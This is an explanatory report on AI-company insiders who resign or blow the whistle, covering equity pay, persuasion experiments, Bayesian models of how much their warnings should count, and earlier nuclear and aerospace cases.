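# AI Company Insiders Who Resign or Blow the Whistle, and How Far They Are Believed

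## Who counts as an insider, and what it means to be persuasive

Since 2019, and in larger numbers since 2024, employees of the leading AI companies have resigned, signed open letters or disclosed internal matters to warn that the technology is dangerous. Listeners have reason to trust these insiders, because few people know more about what the companies are building. But the companies also pay them, employ their friends and have them sign confidentiality agreements, so listeners may wonder how those ties affected what they said.

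An insider is a current or former employee, or a board member, of a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Insiders include both a researcher who spent last month testing an unreleased model and a recruiter who left in 2022 and knows little more about current models than the general public does. An outside critic has never worked at such a company but may be a leading expert on AI.

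### What makes someone a whistleblower

The most widely used definition of whistleblowing, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), is the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of its "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act on the information. Near and Miceli added that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. That condition rules out the heads of AI companies, several of whom also warn about AI. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society". But Amodei has a large say in what Anthropic does. Board members are a harder case, because a director can dismiss a chief executive only with the support of other directors.

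The word "illegitimate" is harder to apply. Near and Miceli held that an employee who objects to a legitimate practice is engaged in "some other form of dissidence", and by legitimate they meant roughly what members and society accept as within the organisation's rights. Training ever more powerful AI models is mostly lawful, but many AI insiders dispute whether it is acceptable. The definition therefore offers no neutral way to decide whether someone who calls the whole enterprise reckless is a whistleblower.

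Other scholars define whistleblowing more narrowly. The sociologist William De Maria, whose definition Martin and Rifkin quote in *The dynamics of employee dissent*, required that the person act wholly or mainly in the public interest and go to someone capable of investigating. The paper *Whistleblowing* argues for a restrictive definition in which disloyalty to the organisation is a necessary part of the act. If a definition includes motive, an opponent can dispute that someone is a whistleblower by questioning their motive, without addressing their claim. *The Sound of Silence*, a Canadian government paper, lists perceived motive and the kind of wrongdoing reported among the main criteria by which people judge whistleblowers.

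For judging evidence, it is more useful to distinguish disclosures of fact from statements of opinion. If an insider says her company released a model without running a safety test it had promised, emails, test logs or colleagues can confirm this, and her character then hardly matters. If she instead resigns and says she no longer trusts the company to handle its models safely, no document can confirm that opinion. How much weight it deserves depends on her honesty, her judgement and how much she has seen, so damage to her reputation also makes the claim less credible.

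An insider's opinion can still be informative. A confidentiality agreement may stop her from describing an incident but leave her free to say how worried she is, in which case her worry reflects evidence that the public cannot inspect. But someone who saw nothing unusual could say the same thing. A staff survey could confirm an insider's report that many colleagues expect a catastrophe, but those colleagues could all be wrong.

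News outlets often call all of this whistleblowing. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios story, called him a whistleblower in the headline but reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, used the same label. The Associated Press and *Fortune* called him a researcher. There is some justification for the looser usage, since a resignation with a warning also involves an insider, an accusation and usually a personal sacrifice, and *The dynamics of employee dissent* notes that the term can cover any act of dissent. The word also makes a better headline. But readers may then mistake a forecast for a revelation, or expect secret information and feel cheated when they find an opinion.

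### What an insider can do

Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* states that in "the great majority of cases", employees who see something wrong first tell someone inside the organisation. When organisations punish such reports, it adds, bad practices tend to worsen until somebody goes to the press or a government agency. The public therefore hears mostly about cases in which internal reporting failed.

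An insider can also simply leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", and Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a silent departure, because people also leave for money, family or a more interesting project. They can learn a little more when several people leave one safety team within a few months. Someone who leaves quietly gives up future pay but keeps good relations with former colleagues and can probably work anywhere in the industry.

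Leaving with a public statement combines exit and voice. It shows that someone with access holds a view strongly enough to give up a job over it, but it may show nothing about what happened inside the company. The speaker risks future work in a small industry where many employers know each other. Contracts can add a financial risk. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let it threaten leavers with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company.

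An open letter signed by employees shows that some people who have chosen to stay are worried, and that at least as many share the worry as signed. Because every signatory has to accept the wording, it tends to be general. Signatories keep their pay, but they still have to face their managers, and people may ask why they stay if they believe what they signed. Staff can also support a warning publicly without a letter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

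An anonymous leak can make internal documents public, which a named resignation seldom does. But the audience cannot judge the leaker's position, expertise or motive, and Near and Miceli observed that anonymity may affect a complaint's credibility. A journalist can restore some of that credibility by checking who the source is and finding a second one. If the company identifies the leaker, it will probably dismiss them and may sue for breach of confidentiality.

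A legal complaint goes to a body that can demand documents and question witnesses. It usually contains the most specific allegations an insider can make, but the public may not see them for months, if ever. The complainant must identify a law the company may have broken, which is an obstacle in AI because much of what worries insiders, such as the speed of development, is legal. The main danger for the complainant is retaliation, and legal protection against it depends on the jurisdiction and the subject of the complaint.

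An insider who testifies before a legislature or a court faces questions they did not choose, often under oath. Listeners learn how the claim holds up under hostile questioning. Sworn statements carry some extra weight because a witness who lies can be prosecuted. Even truthful testimony can lose a witness friends and work. A witness compelled by a subpoena (a legal order to appear) reveals less about their convictions than a volunteer does.

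Martin and Rifkin describe whistleblowing, across organisations in general, as rarely successful and usually disastrous for the whistleblower. AI researchers may fare better than the average employee because several rich companies are competing to hire people with their skills. Whether people expect to succeed also affects whether they speak up. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of United States federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness as one of the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. If the same is true at AI companies, insiders who expect nobody to believe them will tend to stay quiet.

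### How AI companies pay their staff

Frontier AI companies pay employees in equity as well as salary, and for many employees the equity is worth far more. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Fortune (2026) reported.

Equity commonly takes the form of stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, so it gains value only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, mainly staying at the company long enough.

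Employees earn the right to keep their equity gradually, which is called vesting. If a $4 million grant of shares vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two years forfeits half the shares. That half is worth $2 million at the original share price, or $6 million if the price has tripled. Fast growth therefore makes leaving more expensive, and this industry has grown very fast. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first employee share sale in May 2025. Its stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, 26 times as much, although each share gained less than that because the company had issued new ones.

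Many companies add a "cliff", a minimum period of service before any equity vests. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, says employees usually wait a year for the first 25%. Under those terms, an employee who resigns after eleven months leaves with no shares. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Despite that headline, OpenAI removed only the cliff, and its employees still earn their shares over time. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, when its cliff was six.

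Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they have no public market. Employees may owe tax on equity before they can sell any of it, as Wilson explains. Companies ease the problem with tender offers, which let staff sell shares to investors or back to the company at a set price. By June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. It later bought back about $7 billion of shares itself, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Anthropic had held such sales less often, but in February 2026 it was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported.

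These sales leave former employees partly dependent on the company they have left, because the company arranges them and has a say in who may take part. For example, a 2025 OpenAI sale was open to current and former employees with at least two years' service (Fortune, 2025). A critic who has resigned with millions of dollars in vested shares may therefore still need the company's cooperation to sell enough of them to pay a tax bill.

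A stock market listing loosens that hold. Anthropic's terms would let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. Fore puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of some $44 million each. That average overstates what a typical employee could keep. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) describes the total as a gross value, with all the shares behind employees' options and stock units multiplied by the $83 offer price. Option holders must still pay for their shares, and everyone owes tax. The holdings are also very uneven, with at least 400 early hires holding $100 million or more.

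So knowing that someone gave up her job tells us little about how much she lost. A new hire may forfeit all their shares, while a veteran who has already sold a fortune in vested shares may barely notice the loss. Mills makes a similar point about researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. The size of the sacrifice matters because a large one can be what economists call a costly signal, an act that is informative because an insincere person would find it too expensive. Even then, the sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

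### Attention, belief, support and action

A statement is persuasive to the extent that it changes what its audience believes or does. Discussions of AI insiders often confuse persuasiveness with fame. Attention is how many people see a warning, and view counts or press coverage can measure it. Belief is how likely people think the claim is to be true, and measuring it takes a survey, preferably both before and after they hear the claim. Support for policy means wanting a particular law or restriction. Action means that a government or company changes what it does.

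Any of these can occur without the others. Millions of people can read a warning and dismiss it. A reader may come to believe that AI could escape human control but still oppose a pause because they think China would carry on. Another may favour strict regulation because of job losses and think talk of extinction is absurd. A legislature can act because a few members changed their minds, even if the public paid no attention. A company can drop an embarrassing practice without accepting any of the criticism.

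Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The audience figure measures attention, which is easy to confuse with persuasion. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so his promise is weak evidence that the resignation changed his mind or anyone else's.

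An experiment is the cleanest way to test whether an insider is more persuasive than an outside critic making the same claim. Participants read the same warning, randomly attributed to either a former OpenAI researcher or a university professor with equal expertise, while a third group reads no warning. Any difference in belief between the first two groups is the insider's extra persuasive weight, and comparing them with the third group shows whether either speaker changed anyone's mind. The speakers need equal expertise because otherwise the difference might only reflect people's trust in experts.

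Real events rarely allow such a clean comparison. Insiders tend to speak at dramatic moments, get more coverage, and often make different claims from academics. If concern surges after a resignation, the cause might be the speaker's position, the wording, or a hacking incident the same month.

Experiments on audiences cannot settle whether people should believe insiders more than outsiders. Answering that question requires a record of what both groups claimed at the same time, and whether documents, colleagues or investigators later confirmed it.

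## Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest, from 1966 onward

In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published an experiment on how a speaker whom few people respect can still be persuasive. Their speaker, a criminal, was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to *Being human chapter 8 persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly. A criminal stands to lose from tougher policing, so listeners cannot attribute his argument to self-interest and have more reason to think he means it.

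Other experiments mostly agree. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists nine studies, the oldest from 1942. In these studies, speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and impartial than those who took the expected one, and changed more minds. But the effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

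Most of these experiments compared speakers who argued against their own interest with speakers who argued for it. In AI, the equivalent is comparing a researcher who warns about her company with a colleague who defends it. The researcher could easily be more persuasive than her colleague but no more persuasive than an outside critic.

### Two kinds of suspected bias

A listener may suspect that a speaker knows the truth but has a reason to hide it, which psychologists call reporting bias. Or the listener may think the speaker is honest but has a view of the facts slanted by her background, which they call knowledge bias. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken separated these suspicions in a 1978 experiment, which Wood describes. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes might cause the company financial trouble, while gradual ones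 might permanently ruin the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that favoured the environment.

The experimenters led participants to expect knowledge bias by telling them that the lawyer once had ties to industry or to environmental interests. They led participants to expect reporting bias by telling them that his audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Participants thought him sincere but biased when his speech matched his past ties, and insincere when it matched what his audience wanted to hear. In both cases he persuaded them less than when he argued against the position they expected.

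When an AI employee assures a journalist that her company is careful, listeners may suspect her of reporting bias, since her pay depends on the company. If she warns about the company instead, that suspicion largely disappears, but they may still suspect knowledge bias. Some safety researchers joined AI companies because they already feared the technology, and a listener who knows this about one of them will expect her to be alarmed whatever she saw at work.

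In her own experiment, Wood gave 288 female students two interviews with an invented student, Jim H. In one he gave his views on freedom of speech, and in the other he said whether the university should restrict pornography on campus, always taking the opposite side from the reader. His position on pornography followed from his views on free speech for some readers and clashed with them for others. A control group learned nothing about his background, so for them he was the neutral speaker needed for a comparison with an outside critic.

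Readers judged Jim less biased when his position clashed with his earlier views, and they thought factual evidence had influenced him more. They also changed their opinions more than readers for whom his position was predictable. (One sentence in Wood's results states the reverse, but this is almost certainly a slip, because her discussion and choice of statistical test only make sense the other way round.) Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so Wood could not show that a speaker who defied expectations was more persuasive than one with no known leanings. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing an insider with an outside critic, and it shows no clear advantage for the insider.

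Jim's background strongly influenced how readers explained his position, had less influence on how biased they thought he was, and had the least influence on their own opinions. Likewise, people who hear about a resignation may accept that the researcher is honest but hardly change their minds about AI.

Wood had expected readers to dismiss an extreme message whoever it came from, but the extreme version worked as well as the moderate one. This only weakly supports the idea that an unexpected speaker can make an extreme claim believable. In the moderate version Jim thought the university should "possibly" restrict pornography, and in the extreme version "definitely". Telling people that a technology may kill them is a much more extreme claim. Wood also noted that the students did not care much about the topic, and that people may reject extreme views more readily on questions that matter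 to them.

When listeners suspect a speaker of bias, the suspicion can affect their judgment more if the speaker is an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, ran five experiments in which people estimated the value of used cars with the help of advisers who had examined them. The advisers varied in how much they knew about cars, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. An adviser's bias had more effect on people's estimates when he was an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner explain this with a model in which people first adjust an adviser's figure for his loyalties, for example by treating a price from the seller's friend as if it were lower, and then decide how much weight to give it. If people treat AI researchers the same way, seeming impartial or slanted affects a senior researcher's influence more than a junior one's.

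### Going against one's own side

An employee who accuses her company of recklessness often acts against her colleagues' interests as well as her own. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found that audiences react differently to arguments against the speaker's own interest and arguments against the interest of the speaker's group. In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. The writer was a finalist. In one version he argued that he deserved the scholarship, and in another that a rival did. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he supported his rival and 0.83 when he supported himself.

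Other students read that the scholarships would go to a whole group. Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended his university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Readers were surprised when he argued for the children of alumni, but they did not trust him more. His trust rating was 0.87, against 1.36 when he supported his own group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further test with 48 people, in which some of the writers were White children of alumni, also found no gain in trust. Petty and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own group looks both unselfish and disloyal, and that the two impressions cancel out.

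Their second experiment, with 288 students, tested how carefully people read such a message. Each student read either strong or weak arguments for a programme that would let certain students study without paying tuition. The quality of the arguments affected the students' opinions more when the writer was arguing against his own group, which suggests that the students were reading more closely. Priester and Petty had earlier found the reverse for speakers who argued against their own personal interest. Listeners trusted those speakers and examined their arguments less, especially if the listeners did not much enjoy thinking hard.

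Petty and colleagues did not test the case of a researcher who both gives up her shares and criticises her former team. Their results suggest that her financial loss would make people trust her, while her break with her colleagues would make them look harder at her reasons. If so, this scrutiny would hurt a resignation letter with weak arguments more than one with strong arguments. But nobody can join or leave the groups in these experiments. Listeners may find it less disloyal to criticise an employer, particularly one they already dislike.

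Psychologists have also run three studies on politicians who praise an opponent. Participants trusted a candidate who did this more than one who attacked the opponent or praised himself, and were more willing to consider voting for him. Party loyalties did not limit the effect. This fits the scholarship results, since a candidate who praises his opponent puts his own election at risk. But the studies measured what people thought of the candidate, and someone can like a speaker better without believing what he says about anything else.

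### Advocates who follow their own advice

The strongest evidence that a speaker's conduct can change what other people do comes from a campaign to sell solar panels. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) covers 56 Connecticut towns with a total of 1.4 million residents. In each town, a volunteer "ambassador" encouraged residents to install panels through a group purchase scheme. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the scheme themselves, and they recruited 38% more residents than the others.

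Those ambassadors might have been keener, or have lived in towns with better installers. To rule this out, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some ambassadors' roofs were unsuitable for panels, since a roof's shape and shading should have nothing to do with its owner's enthusiasm. The effect remained when they used only the differences in installation that roof suitability could explain.

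They explain it with a theory from the study of cultural evolution, using mushrooms as an example. Anyone can say that a mushroom is safe to eat, but only someone who believes it will eat one. A believer sees little risk in eating it, while anyone else would think it could seriously harm them, so eating it shows what the person really thinks. Other people then use that person's belief as evidence about the mushroom.

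Three online experiments with 1,805 participants tested this explanation. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to install panels. The average rating was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels himself and 3.97 if he had not. Participants' impressions of his beliefs about the scheme statistically accounted for almost all of the difference.

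In the second experiment, 399 people read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador speaking in confidence, either for or against solar power. His private opinion now affected their ratings far more than his actions did. The average rating was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed panels but privately doubted their benefits. This also counts against the idea that people had ignored the first ambassador because they disliked hypocrites, since the man without panels was the hypocrite here and got the higher rating.

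The third experiment, with 1,206 people, covered less common habits, such as buying carbon offsets for flights and wearing a mask in public when ill. Advocates who practised the habit were again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment.

If the same explanation holds for AI insiders, a resignation persuades people by showing that the employee's fear is real, and more direct evidence of that fear should persuade them even more. Leaked private messages in which staff tell each other they are frightened could be more persuasive than a resignation, and messages in which a public critic makes light of the danger could destroy her credibility even if she had given up a fortune.

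### What these experiments can tell us about AI insiders

None of these experiments used a departing AI employee as the speaker or compared one with an outside critic. Still, they suggest that people with no stake in the matter will probably trust a researcher who harms her own interests by warning about her company more than a colleague who defends it.

These experiments do not show that an AI insider who speaks against her own interest will be more persuasive than an equally qualified professor who has never worked for an AI company. The professor has no shares to protect, so listeners have little reason to suspect him of reporting bias. The insider's advantage would have to come from her access to things he has not seen, but none of the experiments varied whether the speaker had seen evidence hidden from everyone else. A useful experiment on AI insiders would vary access and sacrifice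 separately. Some participants might read that the speaker had tested an unreleased model, and others that she had worked in recruitment. Half of each group would also learn that she had given up valuable shares.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI insiders. Readers of Jim H.'s interviews answered questions immediately afterwards and never heard a reply, whereas an AI company can answer its critics for weeks. Neighbours could check what the solar ambassadors recommended by looking at a roof or asking about an electricity bill, but people have no similar way to check a warning that future AI systems may escape human control. An ambassador with panels has also done what he wants his neighbours to do, while an AI researcher who resigns is usually asking for something else, such as a new law.

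### Why a costly or unexpected warning should count for more

The experiments describe how people react to such speakers. Economists and political scientists have worked out when those reactions are justified.

Michael Spence's theory of signalling, published in 1973, began with employers who cannot see how able a job applicant is. If studying is easier for able people, an employer can learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works only if it is harder to acquire for people who lack the quality than for people who have it.

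A sincere and an insincere employee who hold the same shares lose the same amount of money by resigning, so a resignation can be evidence of sincerity only if the two differ in some other way. Suppose resigning costs either of them $2 million in unvested shares and brings publicity worth $1 million in influence and job offers. An employee who thinks the company is harmless would end up $1 million worse off, so he stays. An employee who thinks it is heading for disaster also wants to stop contributing to it, and would pay $1.5 million to do so. Leaving is worth $500,000 to her on balance, so she resigns, and observers can infer that she is afraid.

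If these figures were slightly different, the employees' choices would reveal nothing about their beliefs. If the publicity were worth $2.5 million, both would gain by leaving. If it were worth only $300,000, both would stay, and the public could not tell a frightened workforce from a contented one. Judging a resignation therefore requires asking not only what the person lost, but also what she gained and whether someone without her beliefs would have made the same trade.

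Refusing to sign a nondisparagement agreement, like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers, fits Spence's condition unusually well, because someone with no criticism to make loses almost nothing by signing. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was ready to lose equity he had already earned rather than sign one. An employee without serious concerns would have had little reason to do that. The unvested shares that Jacob Coxon left behind at Anthropic are harder to interpret, because people give up unvested shares whenever they change jobs.

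A speaker's known bias can be informative even if he loses nothing by speaking. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed this in 1985 with a model of a decision-maker who consults an adviser. An adviser who leans towards one option will recommend it in most circumstances, so the decision-maker learns little when he does. If he recommends the other option, he has probably seen strong evidence for it.

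An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and asks an employee who is inclined to defend it. The employee raises an alarm 1% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. An alarm is therefore 30 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 88%. If the employee says the model is safe, the estimate should fall only to 15%.

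If a neutral expert gives the right answer 85% of the time, her warning should raise the estimate to 59%, and her reassurance should lower it to 4%. Her reassurance is much stronger evidence than the employee's, but his warning is stronger evidence than hers. If a critic calls 99% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 70% of safe ones, his warning should raise the estimate only to 26%.

It can be hard to decide which of these people an AI insider resembles. A sales executive with $40 million in shares looks like the employee who defends the model. A researcher who was predicting catastrophe years before she joined the company may be closer to the critic, even if she holds as many shares. Listeners who disagree about her bias can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same words.

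In their book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked how people can learn from speakers whose motives they do not know. A listener has to think that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to tell the truth. That reason can come from shared interests or from outside conditions, such as a penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will check the claim, or something the speaker visibly gives up by speaking.

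A penalty deters lying more when the lie is more likely to be exposed. For example, a false accusation might bring a former employee attention worth $100,000, but a court would make her pay $1 million if anyone exposed it. With a 5% chance of exposure, her expected penalty is $50,000, so she would still gain by lying. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected penalty is $200,000 and she would lose by lying, which makes her claim more believable even before anyone checks it.

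Penalties of this kind add credibility mainly to disclosures of fact, which investigators can check. Nobody can catch a speaker lying about her opinions unless her private messages contradict her.

### What the number of resignations shows

The public often hears about several resignations at the same company rather than just one. A large company will have some alarmed employees even if it is perfectly safe, so the public has to judge whether more people are leaving than one would expect if it were safe.

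An imaginary company has 3,000 staff, each of whom decides independently whether to resign with a public warning. An average of two people a year do so if the danger is grave, and one if it is not. An observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is grave.

He learns very little from knowing only that there has been at least one such resignation this year. The chance of at least one is 86% if the danger is grave and 63% if it is not, so his estimate should rise only from 20% to about 25%. He would learn much more from the exact number.

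| Public resignations in the year | Probability that the danger is grave |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Exactly one | 16% |
| Exactly two | 27% |
| Exactly three | 42% |
| Exactly four | 60% |
| Exactly five | 75% |

The figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the danger is grave. He multiplies these odds by 2^k / e, where k is the number of resignations and e is about 2.718, because k resignations are that many times as likely if the danger is grave as if it is not. Each extra resignation doubles the odds. A single resignation slightly lowers his estimate, because he would expect one at a safe company and more at a dangerous one.

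The estimate also depends on how many people work at the company. If the company had 6,000 staff who behaved in the same way, the averages would be four and two, and five resignations would raise the estimate only to 52%. A news report that counts departures therefore also needs to give the number of staff.

Whether the resignations are independent matters even more. Suppose the staff belong to close groups of five, and all five resign if one of them does. The averages are still two people and one person a year, but five resignations now reflect a single decision. They should raise the observer's estimate from 20% to 29%, whereas five independent decisions would raise it to 75%. Real cases probably fall in between. Colleagues talk to each other before they leave, and a famous resignation can prompt others by making it easier to go or by showing how much attention a warning attracts.

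People can also share a mistake without coordinating. Five researchers who have read the same essays and share a social circle may each decide alone to resign for the same bad reason. Their resignations are better evidence if they reached the same view through different work, for example if one tested models for dangerous behaviour and another handled security. Listeners therefore learn more from a group of resignations if they know what each person saw.

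If legal threats halved the number of public resignations whether or not the danger was grave, a year without any would be less reassuring, lowering the estimate to 13% instead of 8%. Five resignations would raise it to 83%, because so many would be even more surprising at a safe company.

All of these results assume that grave danger doubles the rate of public resignations, but nobody knows the true figure. If danger raised the rate by only a fifth, from an average of 1 to 1.2, five resignations would raise the observer's probability of grave danger from 20% to only 34%. A better estimate would require data on how often employees resigned with similar warnings, both in industries where the danger later proved real and in those where it did not.

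## Engineers and scientists who broke with nuclear power, aerospace and tobacco, 1976 to 1998

Cases from older industries cannot establish that rate, but investigators, courts and historians have examined a few of them for decades. In three of the best-known cases, the insiders held responsible technical jobs, and enough time has passed to judge most of their claims.

### General Electric's nuclear engineers

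In February 1976 three middle managers resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. According to Time magazine, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, Gregory Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Dale Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containments, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor loses its cooling.

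Bridenbaugh knew of a specific fault in GE's Mark I containment, which used a pool of water to condense escaping steam. In 1975, GE's tests of a newer design revealed forces in the pool that the Mark I's designers had not considered, according to *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. If a large pipe broke, air and steam would rush into the pool, and Bridenbaugh feared that the impact could tear the containment apart, as he recalled in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011).

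Bridenbaugh wanted some plants shut until engineers had finished analysing the problem, and he told Today that he left because GE and the power companies refused. At the time, a GE spokesman said the three had never raised "any broad concern" about nuclear power with management. But according to *In Memoriam*, a tribute from campaigners at the Committee to Bridge the Gap who had worked with him, Bridenbaugh had tried to get GE, the NRC and plant operators to act. Both accounts could be true, since he could have argued about forces in a water pool without calling the whole industry unsafe.

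The engineers went much further in public. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet. He feared that the industry would use up the world's uranium and switch to plutonium, a fuel that terrorists could exploit, and he objected to leaving waste for thousands of generations. He did not mention the containment. The three went to work full time for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have tightened controls on reactor safety and waste and removed the cap on the industry's liability for accidents. They also testified before Congress alongside Robert Pollard, an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC. The record of those hearings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), is 1,797 pages long.

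Minor left a company where he had worked for sixteen years, according to *Special Report*, an article published before the vote. All three lost good salaries and probably any chance of working for another reactor maker, but they stayed in the field by founding a consultancy that advised state governments on safety.

GE officials replied that hundreds of people in the industry believed engineers could build safe reactors. Other critics pointed out that the men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group. Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, the men had decided to resign in December, then planned the announcement for maximum effect with another member, James Burch, who ran an antinuclear campaign called Project Survival.

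*Saving the Earth* (Gelber and Cook, 1990), a history that draws on the foundation's own papers, describes the foundation as a new religious movement of prosperous, educated people that tended to hide its religious core from newcomers. It suspended nearly all its other work to campaign for Proposition 15, and opponents sometimes called the whole effort a conspiracy. Gelber and Cook write that the three engineers each decided independently to resign and then chose to act together. They add that some other engineers in the movement, who did not support the measure, reported being told to back it or leave, an ultimatum the movement eventually withdrew.

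This was an accusation of knowledge bias rather than dishonesty, since even Time wrote that no one doubted the men's sincerity. It had some force because the three belonged to one close-knit group, but a person's religion has no bearing on whether a steel structure can withstand a given force. Opponents of AI insiders have since made a similar accusation about ideological ties.

The NRC's independent advisers on reactor safety told Congress that the issues the engineers raised were "for the most part" not new to them. When Congress asked which issues were new, their chairman listed six in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976). NRC staff had already considered four of these, including the need to update training simulators, and had found no problem. Another was standardising control rooms to reduce human error. The last concerned tests of the sprays that cool a reactor's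 core, which GE was still studying for its earliest reactors.

The verdict of "not new" meant that the engineers had revealed little to specialists, but also that specialists already knew about many of the problems. The list looks worse in hindsight, too. When a reactor from another manufacturer partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission put much of the blame on poor operator training and a confusing control room.

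Bridenbaugh was right that the designers of the Mark I containment had left out important forces. In a 1972 memo published by NIRS, an antinuclear group, a government safety expert, Steven Hanauer, had already recommended that the United States stop licensing this type of containment. His superior largely agreed but rejected the idea, partly because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power". GE later strengthened the containments. The industry had begun its review before Bridenbaugh resigned, so it is hard to tell whether his departure made any difference.

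After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, a plant with five Mark I reactors, headlines such as Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* gave the engineers more credit than Bridenbaugh claimed. He told Today that, as far as he knew, the plant had fixed the flaws he had identified. He blamed the earthquake, the tsunami and a containment that was "less forgiving" than some others.

Proposition 15 lost in June 1976 by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to *Proposition Summary*, a record from a University of California law library. Similar measures were already on the November ballot in Oregon and Colorado, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) noted, and they also lost.

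The defeat of Proposition 15 is a poor test of whether people believed the engineers. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, attributed the result partly to voters' sense that the measure was too drastic, after a campaign that stressed higher costs and lost jobs. The consumer campaigner Nader wrote in *A Down-Home Review of Power* that GE itself helped fund the opposition. In *Evaluating nuclear power*, Hensler and Hensler (1979) surveyed more than 1,000 Californians and found that most knew very little about nuclear plants. Respondents' views were most closely tied to whether they believed radioactive waste would harm future generations, a question on which the three reactor engineers had no special authority.

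Days before the vote, California's legislature passed a milder alternative that blocked new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Legislators had begun hearings on the subject in 1975, so the resignations probably contributed little to the law's passage.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments against burning gas. After a cold launch in January 1985, Boisjoly found soot and blackened grease between the two rings of a joint, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring. Laboratory tests suggested that the cold had made the rubber too slow to spring back. At 100°F it sprang back fast enough to keep a joint sealed, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds,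 and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

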